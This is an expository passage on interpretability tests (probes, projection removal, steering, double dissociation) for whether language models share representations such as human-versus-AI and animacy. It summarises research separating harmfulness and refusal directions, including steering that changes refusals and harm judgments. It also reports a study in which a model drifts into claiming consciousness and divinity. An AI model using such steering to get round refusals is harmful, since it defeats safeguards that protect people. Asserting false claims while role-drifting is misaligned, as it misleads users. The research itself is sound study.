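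Structural accounts compare a representation to a map, whose symbols have the same spatial relations as the places they stand for. GPT-3, for example, could name shades of blue from their numerical color codes after seeing examples only of reds, which suggests that it had learned how the colors relate to one another. If two directions represent one concept, they should also have the same relations to other concepts. If the directions for "human" and "animate" represent one concept, then "dog" should be as close to the human end of one as to the animate end of the other. But these relations alone can't determine what a direction represents, because different sets of things can have the same pattern of relations.

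On teleosemantic accounts, a state's content depends on its function. Toads evolved a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects because it helped them catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects in a similar way, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error.

The toad's state could represent flies or small, dark, moving things, and evolution may not settle which if the two nearly always coincided. A shared direction could be ambiguous in the same way. If a model's training text never separated being animate from being human, nothing in its training would determine which of the two the direction represents. Real text does separate them, because it often mentions dogs, corpses and robots.

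Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that offers a good candidate for shared use. The same internal features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and only the last step, producing the word, used separate mechanisms for each language.

### Connotation as meaning

Some people would object that a shared axis is already shared meaning. Osgood and his colleagues called their 1957 book on the semantic differential *The Measurement of Meaning*. If pleasantness is part of what both "soft" and "kind" mean, then the two words share some meaning. Similarly, a model whose direction for human partners includes warmth would have learned part of what people mean by "human".

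The German logician Gottlob Frege held that replacing "dog" with the insulting "cur" changes the tone of a sentence but not the thought it expresses, so the swap can't make a true sentence false.

This disagreement matters less if a paper specifies which part of their meaning two concepts share. "Puppy" and "sunrise" both name pleasant things, but only a puppy needs feeding. A model can use the same representation to judge how pleasant each one is and different representations for everything else. That would be shared use for that one judgment. Connotation causes errors when it affects judgments that people make without it, as when a model rates immoral sentences as less grammatical.

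### Transfer to crossed examples

A researcher can test for overlapping information by training a probe on one concept and applying it to examples in which only the other concept varies. For instance, a probe trained to distinguish human from AI partners could score sentences about dogs and stones that mention neither people nor machines. If the sentences about dogs score higher, the human-versus-AI direction carries some information about animacy.

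High accuracy on this test does not imply a large overlap. Suppose each hidden state is x a + y b plus a little noise, where x and y are 1 or −1 for the two concepts and a and b are directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2. The projection onto a is then

x + 0.2y + noise

Changing y from −1 to 1 raises the projection by 0.4, while the same change in x raises it by 2. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and x stays fixed, the projection ranks an example with y = 1 above one with y = −1 in 99.8% of pairs. Researchers should therefore report the change in projection for the tested concept alongside the change for the concept the probe was trained on.

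A probe trained on one concept can also transfer to another because both sets of examples share an irrelevant feature, such as sentence length or the answer "yes". Even when the concepts overlap, transfer can fail because the probe's weights may cancel noise that takes a different form in the new examples.

### What remains after projection

Another test is to remove one concept's direction and check whether the other concept can still be read. A researcher could remove the component along the animacy direction from every hidden state, then train a new probe to tell human from AI partners. If the new probe does no better than chance, the removed direction contained all the information a linear probe could use to tell them apart.

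Removing one concept's direction rarely stops a probe from detecting another concept, even when the two are closely related. Removing the warmth direction that Scherbakov and colleagues computed would still leave a third of the length of their empathy vector, and with thousands of dimensions, a probe can often detect a concept from a much smaller remainder. The remainder shows that the two directions are different, but later layers may not use the difference.

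The result also depends on how the researcher computed the removed direction. In the earlier example, the first coordinate is the concept plus noise and the second is the same noise. Removing the difference in means leaves only noise, but removing the best probe's direction, (1, −1), replaces both coordinates with their average. That average is half the concept plus all the noise, so a new probe can still partly recover the concept.

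Goldstein and Levinstein mention two methods that remove a concept more thoroughly. Iterated nullspace projection repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction, while LEACE uses least squares to calculate what to remove. With any method, the researcher should first check that the intended concept has been removed.

### Selective steering

Researchers can test whether a model uses two concepts together by steering along one concept's direction and measuring the model's judgments about both. If steering toward "human" makes the model treat its partner as human but does not change its judgments about whether other things are animate, the model uses "human" and "animate" separately in that task.

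Suppose steering along the "human" direction changes the model's judgments of both whether its partner is human and whether the partner can feel pain. The "human" and "pain" directions may overlap, since in simple tasks the effects of steering on other concepts tend to follow the cosine between the directions. But even if the directions were perpendicular, a model that treats its partner as human should infer that the partner can feel pain, because humans can. Asking about something the partner's identity has no bearing on, such as whether a dog in a story feels pain, would help separate inference from overlap.

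When steering changes only one of two judgments, the other may be hard to change. For example, if a model assigns a probability close to 1 to a dog being alive, moderate steering in any direction will probably leave its answer the same. The researcher needs to show that some other vector of similar strength changes the unchanged judgment.

### Double dissociation

A double dissociation test uses two interventions, each of which changes one judgment but not the other. The idea comes from the study of brain damage. Some patients can't form lasting new memories but can repeat a string of digits, and others have the reverse problem. If researchers had found only the first kind of patient, the explanation might be that lasting memory is more easily damaged. Finding both kinds makes that explanation unlikely.

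In a language model, a double dissociation is strong evidence that two concepts are not one, but they may still overlap a great deal. Let u and v be directions of length 1 with cosine c. A researcher can steer along

u − c v

Adding u − c v leaves the projection onto v unchanged, because (u − c v) · v = c − c = 0. Rescaled to length 1, this vector still raises the projection onto u by √(1 − c²), which is 0.46 for the cosine of 0.89 in the first worked example. Swapping u and v gives a vector that changes the projection onto v but not the one onto u. So if the model's judgments depend on these projections, vectors chosen this way can produce a double dissociation for almost any two directions. Steering along u and v themselves would show how much they share.

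### Harmfulness and refusal

The most detailed example of separating two aligned concepts concerns harmfulness and refusal. Assistant models usually refuse harmful instructions and comply with harmless ones, so the two concepts nearly always occur together. Earlier researchers often assumed that a direction for refusal also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), using chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

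They read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that the chat template adds. Both hidden states can reflect the entire instruction, but much of the processing that determines whether the models refuse seems to happen at the template markers.

Zhao and colleagues compared harmful and harmless instructions, including both refused and accepted examples of each. The informative combinations are the unusual ones, such as when Llama 3 refused a harmless finance question about how to "strangle options". The researchers averaged the hidden states of refused harmful instructions and, separately, of accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the unusual cases were closer to.

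At the end of the instruction, the hidden states mostly grouped by harmfulness. Harmful instructions were closer to the harmful average even when the model accepted them, and harmless ones were closer to the harmless average even when it refused them. At the end of the input, the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers.

The harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, which may explain part of the grouping by harmfulness. Alarming words are a less likely explanation, since the refused harmless instructions were written to contain them. But the probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained to detect harmful requests flagged many harmless questions with alarming words, so the choice of token and training examples may matter.

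Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each token. The two calculations differed only in the token, since both used mainly refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones, so the examples alone could not separate the two concepts. The average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. That is low, but for random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions, it would be about six standard deviations above the expected value of zero.

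Steering along either direction could make the models refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer produced refusals 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

To separate the two effects, the researchers added a question after the instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the model judges an instruction harmful, it now answers "Certainly", whereas it would normally refuse. The table summarizes the results for harmless instructions.

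| Direction added | Response to the instruction | Answer to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" |
| Refusal | Usually refuses | Mostly "No" |
| Harmfulness | Sometimes refuses, depending on the model | Often changes to "Certainly" |

With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed answers from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

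The double dissociation is incomplete because steering toward harmfulness changes both the model's judgment of harm and its refusals. This makes sense if the judgment is one cause of refusal. To complete the dissociation, a researcher could steer toward harmfulness while keeping the projection onto the refusal direction at its normal value, then check whether the judgment changes and the refusals don't.

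The test is much more convincing for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. If the harmfulness direction simply produced refusals, adding it would not make the model answer "Certainly". But adding the refusal direction pushes the model toward "No", which is already the correct answer for harmless instructions, so the push could hide an increase in how harmful they seem to the model. Subtracting the refusal direction has the same problem with harmful instructions, because it pushes the model toward "Certainly", which is already correct for them. Using arbitrary letters as answers and switching their meanings would remove this problem.

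Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to the entire input because adding it to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect. The refusal direction therefore did not change the judgment of harm in either case.

Comparing directions across categories of harm also suggests that harmfulness and refusal are different concepts. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of several categories in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89. So the model's representation of harm seems to vary more with the kind of harm than its representation of refusal does.

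Directions from other categories also varied in how well they worked on instructions about hate and violence. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate and violence made the model answer that the instructions were harmless 100% of the time at the best layer. The direction for adult content did equally well, but the one for political campaigning reached only 32%. Swapping directions is a useful test of whether one concept's direction can replace another's.

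Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They tested only small models. They also worded the question about harm differently for different models, because the models sometimes responded to the instruction instead of the question.

### Different directions for reading and steering

A transfer test may examine one direction while a steering test examines another, even if both have the same name. Sadeghi and Becker, whose best probes for truthfulness steered worse than the difference in means, measured how far apart the best directions are by varying λ in a formula:

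w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ_W is the covariance of hidden states within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels noise, and a very large λ gives the difference in means.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading had a λ close to the average variance within the groups, while the best direction for steering had a λ 10 to 316 times that variance. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best reading direction was.

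The gap matters less for sentiment. There, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for reading and steering.

Probes can create a false impression of shared use when they subtract the same noise. Suppose the three coordinates of a hidden state are A + n, B + n and n, where A and B are unrelated concepts and n is noise. The differences in means are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0. The best probes are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which remove the noise and have a cosine of 0.5. Steering along A's probe also raises B's probe score, because it lowers the third coordinate, which B's probe subtracts. But steering along A's difference in means leaves B's score unchanged.

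Metzgar steered with probe weights, so any effect on judgments about attention or emotion could have this cause. Repeating the test with the difference in means would be a simple check.

Reading and steering also differ when researchers transfer directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the hidden states of different models. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, while transferred difference-in-means directions had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own. Similar probes in two models are therefore not enough to show that both models use a concept in the same way.

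### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that stay stable

The components that make a model perform a task can also differ from those that represent the task consistently. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as antonym, synonym and past tense, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few example pairs, and the model had to continue the pattern. The prompts were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple choice.

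An attention block contains many heads, which work in parallel. To find the heads that help the model do the task, Opiełka and colleagues mixed up the example pairs so that the relation disappeared, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, that head helped produce the answer. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is called a function vector.

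They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts had the same relation, whatever the format. The sum of those outputs is a concept vector. The top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap in any of the models.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. But in Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90. A researcher could therefore conclude that relations were nearly the same after comparing them within one format, or that open-ended and multiple-choice antonymy were unrelated concepts after comparing across formats.

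Opiełka and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on prompts that began with antonyms and then switched to French translations. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the first part of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows how antonym vectors from different formats affected the model's output on this prompt.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
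|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" rises by 56 points | "sweet" rises by 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | the beginnings of French words rise most | "sweet" rises by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket rises by 53 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

Concept vectors were more consistent across prompt formats than function vectors, but they usually had weaker effects and barely worked without examples of the task in the prompt. Some of their consistency comes from the researchers choosing attention heads that were stable across these same formats. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may help detect a task that function vectors then carry out, or belong to a backup mechanism.

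A stable vector is good evidence that a model represents something in common between two settings, but the model may make little use of it. A vector with a strong effect may encode the format as well as the concept.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction's relation to a concept can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They paired each question with both answers, so the probes also scored answers the model would not have given.

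After a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, a factuality probe began to score incorrect answers as factual. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. The probes may have learned to detect the expected answer rather than the true one, so the researchers added opposite-day conversations, where the two differ, to the training data.

Even the improved probe reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions related to the conversation's topic. In one conversation, the assistant came to claim that it was conscious. In another, it promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe then scored correct answers to questions about these claims as less factual than incorrect ones, while its scores for general science questions changed little. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra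 questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects. The conversation about consciousness is a less convincing example of reversed truth because the correct answer is disputed. This is much less of a problem with the chakra conversation.

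The effect of steering also sometimes varied between conversations. Adding a direction that normally made the model answer "yes" had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation, but had its usual effect after the one about consciousness. The steering directions came from the token before the answer, so the test doesn't show whether the model uses the directions behind the other results. The study covers few conversations and does not identify a mechanism.

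The probe's direction stayed fixed, but the answers that projected onto its "factual" end changed, so a cosine between two stored directions would not reveal such a change. For human and AI partners, a researcher could repeat the tests at several points in a conversation, including after a role-play in which the partner's identity is part of the story.

### Predictions for animacy, social role and human versus AI

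None of the studies described so far has run all these tests on animacy, social role and human versus AI. The tests could work as follows:

- Transfer: train a probe on human and AI partners, then use it to score dogs against stones for animacy, and human friends against human assistants for social role.
- Projection: remove the animacy direction or the social-role direction, then train a new probe on human and AI partners.
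- Selective steering: steer toward "human", then ask whether a creature in a story is alive, or whether a character is a friend or an assistant.
- Double dissociation: also steer along animacy or social role, and check whether each direction changes its own judgment and spares the judgment about human and AI partners.

Animacy and social role need separate tests because they may align with the human-versus-AI distinction for different reasons. Every entry in the table is a prediction, not an experimental result.

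| Explanation | Transfer | Projection | Selective steering | Double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | No better than with probes for unrelated concepts | Human and AI partners stay easy to tell apart | Effects no larger than those of unrelated directions | Yes |
| Example sentences | Fails when the two sets share neither wording nor style | Partners stay easy to tell apart | The style of answers changes, but not the other judgment | Yes |
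| Co-occurrence in training data | Works best for words that often appear in the same contexts as words for people | Partners become somewhat harder to tell apart | Small changes in the other judgment, if later layers use the overlap | Yes, if the directions also differ |
| Shared axis | Also works for other concepts on the axis, such as natural versus artificial | Partners become harder to tell apart | The other judgment changes in line with the cosine, but not after removing the axis | Yes, after removing the axis from both directions |
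| Shared meaning, as shared use | Works with a gap nearly as large as for human and AI partners | A new probe does little better than chance | Both judgments change by similar amounts | No |
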